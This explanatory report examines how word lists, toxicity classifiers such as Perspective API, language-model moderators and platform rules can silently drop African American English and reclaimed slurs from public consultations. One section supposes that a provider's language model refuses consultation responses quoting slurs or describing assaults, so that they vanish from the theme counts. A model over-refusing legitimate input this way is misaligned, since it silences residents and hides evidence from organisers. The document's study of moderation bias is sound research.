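# How toxicity filters can remove dialect speakers' comments from public consultations

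## What happens to a comment between submission and the consultation's result?

In a public consultation, a public body or other organiser invites written views before it decides something, such as a bus timetable, a housing plan or a policy on police stops. The organiser sets the rules on what people may write. A large consultation can draw thousands of comments, and many organisers use software to screen them for abuse before anyone reads, counts or summarises them.

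Screening software errs more often on some people's writing than on others'. It tends to give higher toxicity scores to African American English (AAE), a variety of English that many, though not all, Black Americans use. It does the same with reclaimed slurs, which are slurs that members of the targeted group use in a friendly, proud or neutral sense. An organiser who acts on those scores may lose more acceptable comments from some groups than from others. Researchers have documented this bias well, mostly using social-media posts and test sentences, but they have hardly measured its effect in real consultations.

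### A comment about a bus route

Suppose a city transport authority proposes to withdraw bus route 14 and asks residents what they think. One resident writes:

> The 14 be late every morning. My mother 71 and she can't stand out there no forty minutes. Don't cut it, fix it.

The comment is invented and uses the grammar of African American English (AAE), which linguists also call African American Language or African American Vernacular English. ORAAL (2018), a University of Oregon collection of resources on AAE, describes the variety's structure as being as systematic as that of other Englishes. The *Survey chapter* of the Atlas of Pidgin and Creole Language Structures reports that some African Americans speak AAE natively and others as a second variety, and that its regional forms share a common core.

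Three features of that core appear in the comment. "Be late" contains the habitual *be*, which marks something that happens regularly. *Uses of the habitual marker*, in the same atlas, gives the example "She be telling people she eight", meaning she is always telling people she is eight. "My mother 71" leaves out the verb *is* (zero copula). "Can't stand out there no forty minutes" uses negative concord, in which two negatives make one negation. The essay *African American Language Is Not Good English* argues against the belief in its title and treats all three features as regular grammar. Not all of them are exclusive to AAE, which, as ORAAL points out, shares many features with other American Englishes.

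This comment is not abusive, and a transport planner could use everything in it. The writer says that the bus is regularly late and that an elderly passenger suffers as a result, and wants the service fixed rather than withdrawn.

Reclaimed slurs are also difficult for filters, because the same word can be an attack from one speaker and a greeting from another. In *Racial Bias in Natural Language Processing*, Shearer, Martin and colleagues (2019) interviewed Su Lin Blodgett, who studies how language software handles dialect. She pointed out that the meaning of the n-word depends on the context and the speaker's race. A filter that receives only the text of a comment has little context and no information about the speaker's race.

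### Five stages, five outcomes

The resident submits the comment through a web form, by email or on a discussion platform. Software, staff or both then screen it against the organiser's moderation rules, and only comments that pass reach the later stages. Some consultations display these comments so that other participants can reply or vote on them, while others keep them private. Aggregation then turns the comments into a result: analysts count themes, software sorts voters into opinion groups, or a language model writes a summary. Finally, the organiser publishes a report based on this result, and most decision-makers will read only the report.

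A filter can act on a comment in five ways, some much more visible to its writer than others.

| What the filter does | What becomes of the bus comment | Can its author notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks it at entry | The form refuses the text, and the organiser may keep no copy | Yes, if the form shows an error or asks for new wording |
| Holds it for review | It waits in a queue until a moderator accepts or rejects it | Often, from a notice or from its failure to appear |
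| Hides it from other participants | The organiser still has it, but nobody else can read it or vote on it | Only by checking from another account, if the site goes on showing it to its author |
| Leaves it out of the aggregation | It may stay on the public page, yet no count, group or summary includes it | No, unless the organiser says so |
| Downweights it | It still counts, but it ranks lower or fewer people see it | Hardly, since a comment can attract few votes for many reasons |

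Most of these options also exist in ordinary comment sections. In *The fabrics of machine moderation*, Rieder and Skop (2021) studied how websites use automated toxicity scores and found that the scoring service leaves most decisions to the website. The website decides whether to use a score to flag the comment for a moderator, warn the writer before posting, or hide the comment or make it less visible. It also decides whether to tell the writer afterwards and let them contest the decision. Leaving a comment out of the aggregation is more specific to consultations, because a newspaper's comment section does not normally have to produce a result. It amounts to silent exclusion when the organiser neither tells the writer nor mentions the omission in the report.

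One outcome can also lead to another. If no moderator reviews a held comment before the consultation closes, the comment is left out of the result even though no one rejected it. On a platform that builds opinion groups from votes, a hidden comment collects no votes and so contributes almost nothing. Human reviewers also don't always read each comment carefully. Rieder and Skop describe Moderator, a tool that Jigsaw, a Google unit, developed with the *New York Times*, in which staff move sliders along the toxicity score and act on whole sets of comments at once.

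### How the software arrives at a verdict

A toxicity classifier is a model that scores how likely readers are to see a text as rude, hateful or abusive. Its makers train it on labelled examples. For Perspective API, Jigsaw's widely used classifier, at least ten crowd workers rated each comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". Rieder and Skop report that the workers did not see the conversation around each comment. Training adjusts a neural network until its outputs come close to the workers' labels. The network then scores new text using the statistical associations it has learned between the labels and words or combinations of words.

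The classifier gives each new comment a score between 0 and 1. The score expresses likelihood, not severity, so a mild insult that everybody recognises can score higher than a veiled threat. Sources disagree about what the likelihood refers to. In ModsysML's *Google*, a copy of Jigsaw's guidance for developers, a score of 0.9 means that nine in ten people would find the comment toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reject that reading in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*. They point out that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a data set that was half toxic and half not, so a score reflects the model's confidence under a mixture that no real body of comments resembles. If they are right, an organiser has no good reason to treat 0.8 as a forecast that eight in ten residents would object.

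A filter acts on a comment only if its score is above a threshold that somebody has set. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* gives the example of a spam filter that scores one email 0.99 and another 0.51. A threshold of 0.5 sends both to the spam folder, while 0.95 sends only the first. The Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*, older documentation for a commenting system used by news sites, gives a default threshold of 0.8. A writer whose comment scores above it gets a warning and a chance to rephrase. If the new version still scores above it, the comment stays off the page while it waits for a moderator.

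If a classifier gives the bus comment a toxicity score of 0.62, Coral would publish it immediately under its default threshold, but an organiser who had chosen 0.6 would hold it. Raising the threshold holds fewer acceptable comments but lets more abuse through, and the choice often depends on staffing. According to the guidance that ModsysML reproduces, a site with few moderators might publish everything below 0.9 and review the rest.

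If a filter flags the bus comment, it has produced a false positive, an acceptable comment wrongly treated as toxic. The false positive rate is the share of all acceptable comments that meet this fate. Google writes it as

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{FP}{FP + TN}$$

where *FP* counts the acceptable comments that the filter flags and *TN* ("true negatives") the acceptable comments that it lets pass.

In an invented example, a consultation receives 1,000 comments, of which 100 are abusive and 900 acceptable under the organiser's rules. The filter catches 80 of the abusive comments and also flags 45 acceptable ones, so its false positive rate is 45 out of 900, or 5%. But it flags 13 of the 100 acceptable comments written in AAE (13%) and only 32 of the other 800 (4%). Because the filter classified 935 of the 1,000 comments correctly, a supplier could still truthfully advertise 93.5% accuracy. Google's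 *Mitigating Unfair Bias in ML Models with the MinDiff Framework* (2020) recommends comparing false positive rates between groups, because a fair filter should not be more likely to remove safe comments from one group than from another. The calculation assumes that someone has correctly judged which comments are acceptable, and people who do not know a dialect can get that wrong.

Some filters are word lists, which are much simpler than classifiers of this kind. A word list flags any text that contains a listed word or part of a word, regardless of meaning, and gives no score. Anyone can inspect it, and its mistakes are easy to predict. Shearer and colleagues give an example from chatbots, where lists that included ethnic slurs also filtered out "Japan" and "Pakistan" because those names contain the slurs. A word list would pass the bus comment, which contains no listed word, but would stop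 any comment containing a reclaimed slur that is on the list.

A language-model moderator is a large language model that judges a text against a moderation policy. Its developer may have trained the policy into the model, or the organiser may write it into the prompt, the instructions that accompany each comment. An organiser could write that comments should not be removed for being in dialect and that even angry criticism of officials is welcome, but would still need to test whether the model applies those instructions evenly.

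### Perspective API and what comes after it

Perspective was long the standard toxicity scorer, and much of the research on dialect bias concerns it. Jigsaw launched it in 2017 as a free service that scored texts sent in by websites. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, according to Hartmann and colleagues, and its users included the *New York Times* and Vox Media.

Its purpose was to protect participation. Rieder and Skop trace the project to a meeting with women who had been targets of Gamergate, an online harassment campaign, and to a Pew survey in which 27% of American internet users said they had held back from posting after seeing someone harassed. An organiser has the same reason to screen comments, because residents may well stay away from an abusive discussion. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* accordingly defines a toxic comment as a rude,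 disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave. Hartmann and colleagues note that, under the raters' looser instructions, a comment could be labelled toxic for rudeness alone, whether or not it would drive anyone away. That matters in a consultation because the authority may need to hear a blunt complaint about itself.

The makers offered the scores to assist human judgement, not to replace it. Google's launch announcement, *When computers learn to swear*, proposed that publishers use them to flag comments for moderators, show writers how their words might come across, or let readers sort a discussion. Conversation AI, the research effort behind the tool, advised against automated moderation because the models made too many errors. Some of those errors involved plain descriptions of people, which Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* attributes to training data in which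 most comments that named a race, religion or gender were toxic. Residents answering a consultation on police stops can hardly avoid words that name these groups.

According to Hartmann and colleagues' review of 241 papers that use or study Perspective, the service disproportionately flags AAE and reclaimed slurs. They also report that it scored only the first 501 characters of a text, which would leave most of a long consultation response unexamined, and that Jigsaw retrained the model without giving users a fixed version to refer to. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of test prompts with a later version, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way. In a consultation that runs for several months, two identical comments could therefore be treated differently even if the threshold stayed the same.

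Jigsaw is closing Perspective. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service and offers users no direct help with moving to another tool. Jigsaw says that AI capabilities have evolved and that demand for a standalone tool has fallen. People most often propose language-model moderators as replacements. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a thread among users of the forum software Discourse, one contributor recommends a language-model feature that customers already use, saying that it does everything Perspective does and adapts to each community.

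Hartmann and colleagues are more reserved. They think models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, which take a written policy as part of their input, can handle context better than Perspective did. But with these models, whoever writes the prompt defines toxicity, and users track prompt versions no more carefully than Jigsaw tracked its models. Findings about Perspective, good or bad, do not carry over, so an organiser who switches tools this winter will have to test the new one from scratch.

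### How the concern reached government

Most early work on biased language software dealt with social media. In August 2019, Shearer and colleagues extended the concern to public bodies in a report for Oxford Insights, a consultancy that advises governments on technology. They drew on existing research and interviews with four specialists to examine sentiment analysis, which estimates whether people write about a policy with approval or anger, and chatbots that answer citizens' questions. They argued on democratic grounds that if software that handles communication between citizens and government misreads some citizens, those citizens have less of a voice, even though no official intended it.

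The report does not examine consultation filters. It discusses Perspective only as an illustration and says that no government system was then using the example it describes. But one of its scenarios comes close to silent exclusion. Blodgett and her colleague Brendan O'Connor had found that language-identification software often failed to recognise tweets in AAE as English. A politician who used a tool to collect all English-language posts on a topic would then under-represent AAE speakers without knowing it, even though nobody had judged any post offensive.

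The report also tested a commercial tone analyser on British slang. The analyser rated "The service was mad good" as strongly angry. A comment like that could pass every filter and still be counted as negative when the responses are aggregated.

Shearer and colleagues also suggest that people may adjust their language on an official feedback form and write something closer to standard English than they would on social media. If they do, filters would process less AAE in consultations than the research on tweets suggests, and would wrongly remove fewer comments. They call this an assumption that would need testing.

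## Which consultation platforms filter automatically, and what do they tell participants?

The automatic filter that consultation platforms most often describe is a word list. Go Vocal, Social Pinpoint and Engagement Hub each use one to stop comments at entry. Go Vocal and EngagementHQ also run software that checks comments for abusive language after submission, and people decide what to do with the comments it flags. Polis, which governments in Taiwan, Finland and several other countries have used, relies on the organiser to accept or reject what participants write.

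Suppliers' help pages and councils' published rules are the main record of these practices. They describe what should happen to a flagged comment, but they rarely state how many comments the software flags and never state how its error rate varies by dialect.

### Word lists at the point of entry

Go Vocal, founded as CitizenLab, checks posts against a list of common offensive words in each language it supports. Moreau writes in *Protecting and Moderating your platform* that the filter blocks a post containing a listed word and prompts the writer to edit it. An older Go Vocal help page uses "shitty" as an example, so a resident who called a transport service shitty would have to reword the complaint before submitting it. Organisers can ask the support team to add single words, but not phrases, or they can switch the filter off.

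Social Pinpoint's form also refuses any contribution that contains a banned word. The list comes with hundreds of words, and organisers can add to it, delete from it or disable it, according to Social Pinpoint's *Moderate Public Content*. The company advises them to check that the list suits their organisation. An organiser who expects residents to use a reclaimed slur could remove that word. But Social Pinpoint's own moderators work from nine rules that customers cannot change, one of which covers offensive language that is not on the list. The form would then accept a comment containing the reclaimed slur, but the moderators might still hide it until the organiser ruled on it.

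Engagement Hub's *Flexibility in moderating stakeholder’s public comments is key* advertises the third word list, a profanity filter that stops participants from entering the words as they type. The company also offers "automated moderation", which means that comments go online immediately and staff can take them down later. An organiser comparing suppliers by their feature lists could easily mistake this for a classifier.

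All three platforms tell the writer immediately that something is wrong, which most later steps don't do. But a writer whose reclaimed slur is blocked by a word list has no way to explain the context, and can only reword the comment or give up. If the writer gives up, the organiser may never know. Social Pinpoint runs its word filter before a contribution enters the moderation system, so a refused comment presumably never gets the ticket that records the date, text and status of other contributions.

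### Flagged comments that go to a person

Go Vocal's second filter uses natural language processing (software that analyses text) to look for abusive or toxic language in English, French, German, Spanish and Portuguese. When it flags an idea, the platform notifies administrators, who decide whether to delete the idea or make it private. The idea stays public in the meantime, so a wrongly flagged idea is not removed or hidden unless an administrator agrees with the flag.

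Go Vocal emails people an explanation when an administrator deletes their comment, but not when an administrator deletes their idea or proposal. Moreau advises organisers to notify the person separately in those cases if they think it necessary. In most consultations the ideas and proposals are the actual input and the comments are replies to them, so the automatic notice covers the less important case. Administrators can also edit an idea, which would keep the resident's point in the record but might change the wording.

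Granicus, which sells the EngagementHQ platform, says on its *EngagementHQ* page that the software screens every contribution on submission, removes spam and searches for "high-risk language". That phrase could refer to either a word list or a classifier. Flagged posts go to a human moderator before anyone else can see them. Moderators also review all other contributions to forums, maps and idea boards within two hours. When they remove one, they email the participant a reason, and the participant can revise the text and post it again. The organiser can read all removed contributions and ask for them to be restored.

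Granicus says it removes less than 1% of all content. This is a supplier's marketing figure, and even if it is accurate, the rate could be much higher for a small group of writers. The company does not moderate surveys and polls, because their answers are not public, so any filtering of survey comments is done by the organiser during analysis.

Two councils that use EngagementHQ pass these commitments on to residents. Canterbury City Council in England promises in its *Forum Etiquette & Moderation* to send an email that names the broken rule and invites a new version, and it gives an address for anyone who disagrees. The City of Regina in Canada uses almost the same wording in its own *Forum Etiquette & Moderation*. Both documents describe human moderators but don't mention automatic screening, so residents would learn which rule they had broken but not that software had flagged their comment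 first.

A human check does not necessarily correct the software's error. Canterbury tells residents that moderators can see only a user's public name and contributions. This protects privacy, but it gives a moderator little more information than a classifier has about whether the writer of a slur belongs to the group it targets. The rules are also broad. Canterbury City Council and the City of Regina both prohibit foul language and say their sites are not the place to accuse anyone of wrongdoing or incompetence. A moderator who followed those rules closely in a consultation on police stops could remove a good deal of relevant testimony, even without a classifier.

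Social Pinpoint's moderators hide doubtful posts and leave the organiser to approve or reject them. An organiser who rejects a post chooses a reason from a menu and may tick a box to notify the author, which works only if the site has collected the author's email address. Social Pinpoint calls notification good practice, but the process does not require it.

The *Moderation Policy* of Ku-ring-gai Council in New South Wales, which runs its consultations on Engagement Hub, mentions the profanity filter but states that the moderator has "no obligation" to notify users if a contribution is unsuitable. Engagement Hub requires commenters to register and verify an email address before they post, so a lack of contact details would not prevent notification. The council also does not tolerate direct complaints about itself, so a resident whose comment failed to appear could not tell whether the cause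 was a word in it, a criticism of the council or a delay.

### How a statement drops out of a Polis result

Polis is open-source software that shows participants one short statement at a time and asks them to agree, disagree or pass. They cannot reply to one another, but they can add statements for others to vote on. The software sorts voters into opinion groups and reports where they agree and differ. Because the results are based on these votes, rejecting a statement also keeps it out of the results.

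*Moderation*, a guide from the Computational Democracy Project, the American nonprofit that maintains the software, describes two schemes. Under strict moderation, the default, participants see a new statement only after the organiser accepts it. Under permissive moderation, they see it immediately, and the organiser can remove it later. A statement left unmoderated stays visible in a permissive conversation and hidden in a strict one. An organiser who falls behind with the queue in a strict conversation can therefore exclude a statement without making any decision about it.

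Toxicity is only a small part of what organisers look for. The Computational Democracy Project recommends rejecting spam, duplicates and statements that contain more than one idea, since nobody can tell which idea a vote refers to. The University of Melbourne's *Polis conversation moderation* adds profanity, hate speech and factual claims that are hard to verify. The bus comment might well be rejected for making several points at once. The recommended remedy is to enter each point as a separate "seed" statement, meaning one that the organiser supplies. Residents could then vote on each point, but the organiser would choose the wording and might not keep the dialect.

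People normally decide whether to remove a comment. Polis's configuration guide lists an optional spam filter, Akismet, but no toxicity classifier, though anyone running their own copy of the software could add one.

Rejecting a statement affects the calculation as well as what appears on screen. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, reconstructed the procedure from the source code and data from past conversations. The software arranges the votes in a table with one row per participant and one column per statement. In the exported data, an agreement is 1 and a disagreement is −1. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which participants differ most and uses them to place everyone on a two-dimensional map. The software then groups people who are close together on the map.

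Before each calculation, the software replaces the column of votes for every rejected statement with zeros. In a strict conversation, it also does this for unmoderated statements. Suppose 200 people vote identically on every statement except the bus comment, which 100 support and 100 oppose. Once the organiser rejects that comment, all 200 rows are the same and the map no longer shows the split over route 14. An analyst can still find the votes in the files that Polis exports, but they no longer affect the groups in the report.

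The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges that participants get no feedback on whether the organiser accepted their statement. They can't easily work it out either, because the software chooses which statements each person sees, and a statement missing from one screen may be showing on another. The guide recommends publishing the full data when the conversation ends and telling participants in advance. The published file includes rejected statements and marks them as rejected, so a persistent participant can find out, but only after voting is over. The fields that Gelauff lists for each statement include its author, time, moderation state and votes, but not the reason for the decision.

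Participants can't appeal a rejection within the software, and the organiser can't restore a rejected statement. To correct a mistake, the organiser has to paste the text into a new seed statement, which starts without the original's votes and appears in the data as the organiser's.

### Statements that stay in but reach fewer people

Polis can also downweight a statement that its organiser has accepted. The software does not show all statements equally often. It draws the next one at random, with weights that favour some statements over others. Gelauff derived the weights from the source code:

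$$p=\frac{P+1}{S+2},\qquad a=\frac{A+1}{S+2}$$

$$\text{priority}=\left[(1-p)(E+1)\,a\,\left(1+8\cdot 2^{-S/5}\right)\right]^2$$

Here *A* is the number of agreements, *P* the number of passes and *S* the total number of votes. *E* measures how strongly the statement separates participants on the map. The last factor gives new statements an advantage that fades as votes arrive.

Passes sharply reduce a statement's weight under this formula. Take two statements with five votes each and the same value of *E*. The first has four agreements and one pass, so *a* and 1 − *p* are both 5/7. The second has one agreement and four passes, so both are 2/7. After squaring, the first statement has about 39 times the weight of the second. Gelauff warns that a few early passes can keep participants from seeing a statement for a long time.

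If participants vote "pass" on statements whose grammar they find unfamiliar, this mechanism would push comments in AAE down the order without any toxicity score. The formula alone cannot show whether they do, so this needs research. The mechanism also has not always applied. Polis chose statements with equal probability until January 2018, and did so again between March 2025 and July 2026 because of a software error.

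Go Vocal has a simpler version of the same effect. Moreau lists "downvote-based self-moderation" among its protections, meaning that posts other participants dislike rank lower. On both platforms, the author can still see the statement online and gets no sign that few people are reading it.

### Rejections in 119 Polis conversations

Gelauff searched the web for published Polis data and obtained usable files from 271 conversations. He based most of his analysis on 119 of them, each with at least 100 voters and a clear period of activity. He could establish the moderation policy for 115 of the 119, and 59 of those (51%) were strictly moderated. The share was 37% in the wider set, so many organisers evidently don't use strict moderation, even though the developers now make it the default.

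For his rejection figures, he instead groups conversations by the share of available statements that participants voted on. The median was 93% in "exhaustible" conversations and 15% in "open-ended" ones. These labels do not correspond to strict and permissive moderation.

| Kind of conversation | Number of conversations | Statements by participants | Accepted | Rejected | No decision | Share rejected, pooled | Share rejected, median conversation |
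|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustible | 48 | 5,418 | 1,825 | 2,616 | 977 | 48.3% | 14.0% |
| Open-ended | 64 | 31,948 | 12,375 | 14,310 | 5,263 | 44.8% | 30.1% |

The pooled and median shares give very different impressions. Pooling counts every statement equally, so a few huge conversations dominate the figure. The median is the better guide to what a typical organiser does because it gives each conversation the same weight. In half of the exhaustible conversations, organisers rejected 14% or less of what participants wrote. But the pooled figure is the relevant one for the average statement, and a participant is more likely to be in a large conversation than a small one.

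About one statement in six received no decision. Those in strict conversations stayed hidden and counted as zero, as if the organiser had rejected them, while those in permissive conversations remained open to votes. The table doesn't separate the two groups, so the rejection figures understate, by an unknown amount, how many statements dropped out.

Organisers made these decisions on many grounds, including duplication and irrelevance, and Gelauff did not examine the dialect of the statements, so none of this measures toxicity filtering or dialect bias. Removal rates also depend heavily on the purpose of moderation, which helps explain why Granicus claims a much lower rate, under 1%. EngagementHQ's moderators remove posts that break the rules of conduct, whereas Polis organisers also try to keep the list of statements short and clear enough to vote on.

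Some rejected ideas also survive in another form, because an organiser who wants to correct a typing error in Polis has to reject the statement and enter a new one. Gelauff looked for such replacements by comparing the seeds that organisers added during a conversation with participants' statements. Of those seeds, 9.8% closely resembled a statement a participant had submitted earlier, and 0.2% resembled one submitted later. If the resemblance were a coincidence, the two percentages should have been similar. He found at least one such match in 26 of the 70 conversations where organisers had added seeds midway, though he could not confirm that any particular pair was a replacement.

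Gelauff counted 180,944 votes on statements that organisers later rejected. Polis had recorded 11% of these automatically, because it assumes that people agree with their own statements. Participants cast the rest themselves, about 161,000 votes, and had no reason to expect that they would not count. Gelauff gives the total for "the corpus". If that means all 271 conversations, as it does elsewhere in his work, the total is 2.1% of the votes. If it means only the 119, the total is 2.6%.

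He also compared 1,212 rejected statements that had at least ten votes from other participants with statements from the same conversations with as many votes. Agreement was 9.3 percentage points lower for the rejected statements. Most of the difference came from passes, which were 6.7 points higher, while the rise in disagreement was too small to distinguish from chance. That pattern fits organisers removing confusing or irrelevant statements better than organisers suppressing unpopular opinions. It provides little evidence about strict conversations, though, because a statement that the organiser rejects straight away there never collects ten votes.

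### Language models and toxicity scores in research systems

Reading thousands of statements takes time, so Bhatia and Sukthankar (2024) tested whether a language model could do the moderating. In *Moderating Democratic Discourse with LLMs*, they gave the open model Mixtral the Polis moderation guidelines and had it judge statements from five past conversations, one held in Bowling Green, Kentucky, and four in New Zealand. They tried eight versions of the instructions and compared the model's decisions with those of the original human moderators.

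They measured success with the F1 score, which reaches 1 only when the model rejects every statement that the humans rejected and no others:

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

*TP* is the number of statements that both the model and the humans rejected, *FP* the number that only the model rejected, and *FN* the number that only the humans rejected. The simplest instructions, which asked the model to label each statement "accept", "reject" or "unsure", scored highest but averaged only 0.24. The false positive rate was 6%.

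In Bowling Green, human moderators rejected 289 of 896 comments. The model's F1 of 0.26 and false positive rate of 6% imply that it correctly rejected roughly 50 of those 289 and wrongly rejected about 36 of the other 607. These estimates are back-calculated and ignore the few comments on which the model gave no clear decision. It missed most of the comments that the moderators had rejected partly because it assessed each comment alone and could not reliably recognise duplicates.

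Bhatia and Sukthankar call the false positive rate low and recommend the model as an assistant to human moderators, not a replacement. They argue that a wrong rejection does more harm than a wrong acceptance, because participants can vote down a poor statement but are unlikely to see one that the moderator has removed. However, the rate in their own results varied with the instructions given to the model. On the New Zealand conversation about fresh water, it was 10% with the simplest instructions and 27% when the model was asked to extract the ideas in each statement and reason about them before deciding.

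The trial also could not have detected dialect bias. It treated the human moderators' decisions as correct, so if they had rejected acceptable statements in AAE, a model that did the same would have scored better. Bhatia and Sukthankar mention inherited bias as a risk but report no results by dialect. Mixtral is also an old model, and newer ones may perform quite differently.

Other systems use a toxicity score before the discussion starts. *Machine Learning for Enhancing Deliberation in Online Political Discussions and Participatory Processes* (Behrendt, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) reviews 23 tools for online discussion and its analysis. One of them, a prototype called Potluck, uses Perspective to screen what participants write, and will need a different scorer once Jigsaw closes Perspective. PublicInput, which sells consultation software, has also tested Perspective. Your Priorities, a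 platform for collecting and debating ideas, has its own detector for inappropriate content. RHETORIC, built for news comments, classifies each comment and sends those that seem uncivil to a moderator before publication. Its users did not always agree with the algorithm's decisions.

Comments excluded from a consultation can also be missing from later research. Bhatia and Sukthankar describe the 607 accepted comments from Bowling Green as the ones left "for analysis". Anyone who summarises the town's opinions from those 607 also leaves out the 289 comments the organiser excluded, and readers may not realise it. Gelauff encourages organisers to run their own analysis after a conversation closes, partly because the groups Polis reports depend on the order in which votes arrived and he could not reproduce them from the exported data. An organiser who does this must decide whether to include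 the rejected statements, and can report that decision.

### Responses that a model provider might refuse

An organiser who never filters comments could still lose some to another company's filter. Suppose the transport authority uses a commercial language model to identify the main themes in each response. The company that runs the model may apply its own safety filter to incoming text. If the filter blocks a response that quotes a racial slur or describes an assault at a bus stop, the authority's software might receive an error or an empty answer. If the software skips errors, that response would be left out of the final theme count.

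Responses could go missing this way, though this has not been observed. The closest support in the literature is a general warning. Behrendt and colleagues report that Tsai and colleagues, who studied generative AI on participation platforms, named over-censorship by AI agents as a fundamental risk. How often responses might go missing would depend on the provider, the topic and how the organiser's software handles errors. The resident would have no way of noticing, because the submission form would have accepted the response normally. The organiser would notice only by checking that every response had produced an answer.

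### Which steps give notice

The documented practices fall under the five outcomes as follows.

| Outcome | Where it occurs | What the author learns |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked at entry | Word lists on Go Vocal, Social Pinpoint and Engagement Hub | The form refuses the text or the word, and Go Vocal asks for an edit |
| Held for review | Flagged posts on EngagementHQ; new statements on Polis under strict moderation | EngagementHQ emails a reason if moderators remove the post; Polis gives no feedback |
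| Hidden or removed | Decisions by moderators or organisers on all five platforms | EngagementHQ emails a reason; Go Vocal does so for comments but not for ideas; Social Pinpoint leaves it to the organiser; Ku-ring-gai accepts no duty to notify; Polis gives no feedback |
| Left out of the aggregation | Rejected statements on Polis, and unmoderated ones under strict moderation | Nothing, unless the organiser publishes the data |
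| Downweighted | Ranking by votes on Go Vocal; choice of the next statement on Polis | Nothing beyond what the author can infer from a lack of votes |

Participants are most reliably told about filtering that happens when they submit a comment, and are seldom told about filtering that happens when the organiser calculates a result. Organisers tend to know more about the later filtering than the earlier. When a word list blocks a comment, the author knows but the organiser may have no record of it. A Polis organiser who rejects a statement has its text and votes, but the author is not told. Of the five platforms, only EngagementHQ promises to email the author a reason and give the organiser a copy of the removed post. That promise covers only what the public can see on the site, not the spreadsheet in which an analyst later counts the comments.

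## Why do toxicity classifiers score African American English higher, and can training correct it?

Toxicity classifiers give AAE higher scores mainly because of the examples they learn from. Researchers often collected those examples by searching for offensive words, some of which AAE speakers use without meaning offence. Crowd workers then labelled the examples without knowing anything about the writers. A classifier trained on these labels treats words common in AAE as signs of abuse.

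Better training can reduce the error but has not removed it. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared several fixes, and the best one cut the share of acceptable AAE tweets that a classifier wrongly flagged from 16.8% to 12.7%. This evidence comes from social media, so it is a better guide to which way a consultation's filter is likely to err than to how often.

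### Searching for abuse

Abuse makes up a small part of ordinary conversation, so a random sample of posts contains few examples to train a classifier on. Many researchers have therefore searched for abusive posts. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, examined five sets of labelled tweets and described how each team had collected them. One team searched Twitter for 17 terms that it considered hateful, and another used ten keywords and phrases. Davidson had helped build a 2017 set by searching for terms from Hatebase, a crowdsourced dictionary of hate speech. A set published in 2018 combined a random sample with negative tweets that contained Hatebase terms.

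These searches can pick up a lot of harmless AAE. Davidson and colleagues found the n-word, spelled with a final -a, in about 2.25% of tweets whose language resembled that of Black Americans, compared with 0.15% of tweets whose language resembled that of White Americans. A search that includes the word therefore picks up a much larger share of the first group of tweets.

The 2017 set also has little ordinary conversation to balance this. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) report that 19,190 of its 24,783 tweets are labelled "offensive", 1,430 "hate speech", and only 4,163 (17%) neither. The set built from 17 search terms has a different flaw, which is that two users wrote 70% of its "sexist" tweets and one user wrote 99% of its "racist" ones. But the method of collection can't be the whole explanation, because AAE also correlates with abuse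 labels in the 2018 set, where more than half of the tweets are labelled normal.

### Labelling without context

Crowd workers usually see only the text of a tweet. Sap and colleagues tested whether more information would change the workers' labels. They collected five ratings of each of 1,351 tweets under three conditions, with different workers in each. Workers in the control condition saw only the text. In the second condition, they also saw the tweet's dialect, as inferred by software. In the third, they read that the writer of an AAE tweet was probably Black.

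The workers then judged whether each tweet could offend anyone. Their answers for the AAE tweets were as follows.

| What the workers saw | Yes | Maybe | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 42.5% | 25.1% | 32.3% |
| Text and likely dialect | 33.1% | 22.7% | 44.1% |
| Text and likely race of the writer | 30.1% | 28.4% | 41.4% |

Workers also said whether a tweet offended them personally. The share of "yes" answers fell from 26.9% to 23.2% when they knew the likely dialect and to 18.0% when they knew the likely race. Only the drop to 18.0% was statistically significant.

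But besides information about the writer, the workers were given instructions saying that certain words, and the suffix "-ass", are harmless in AAE, so some may simply have followed this advice. About three-quarters described themselves as White, and Sap and colleagues acknowledge that a wish not to seem prejudiced could have affected the answers. The experiment shows that labels depend heavily on what labellers know, but it can't show that the milder labels were correct, which people who speak the dialect would have to judge.

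### Do Black labellers flag fewer comments?

The two largest comparisons don't support the expectation that Black labellers would flag less and that a more diverse group of labellers would therefore solve the problem.

Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, recruited three pools of American raters: one African American, one LGBTQ and a control pool of people who were neither. Five raters from each pool judged each of 25,500 news comments. Across all the comments, the toxicity ratings of the African American and control pools did not differ significantly (p = 0.132). The two pools disagreed strongly on about 12.4% of the comments, and of these the control pool rated 7.2% toxic and the African American pool 4.5%. Where disagreement was low, both pools rated 2.3% toxic.

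The disagreements also went in both directions. Every control rater but no African American rater labeled as toxic a sarcastic remark that someone was "not brown enough" to count as a terrorist. The reverse happened with a comment that stressed that a killer was black and the victims white. African American raters were slightly less likely than the control pool to see insults, but more likely to see threats and attacks on someone's identity.

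Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, analysed 501,540 ratings that 16,221 American crowd workers had given to comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. They compared people who had judged the same comment and estimated that the probability of wanting it removed was 35% for Black respondents, 39% for Asian respondents and 33% for Hispanic respondents, all higher than for White respondents. The workers were not a representative sample of Americans, and the comments were deliberately selected to include many that were likely to be toxic.

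Neither study tests AAE directly. Goyal and colleagues selected many of their comments because they mentioned Black or LGBTQ people, and Chen and Lee do not break down their main results by dialect. Black raters could well want more of the racist posts removed than other raters do, and still recognise harmless AAE that those raters would flag. To test this, researchers would need AAE speakers to label text in AAE. Without that evidence, an organiser should not assume that a filter trained on labels from more Black raters will make fewer mistakes on the dialect.

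### Turning five opinions into one label

A training set normally needs one label for each text, even where the labellers disagreed. At least three people labelled each tweet in the 2017 set, and five labelled each tweet in the 2018 set. Sap and colleagues used the majority label for the 2017 tweets and dropped tweets whose labels were tied.

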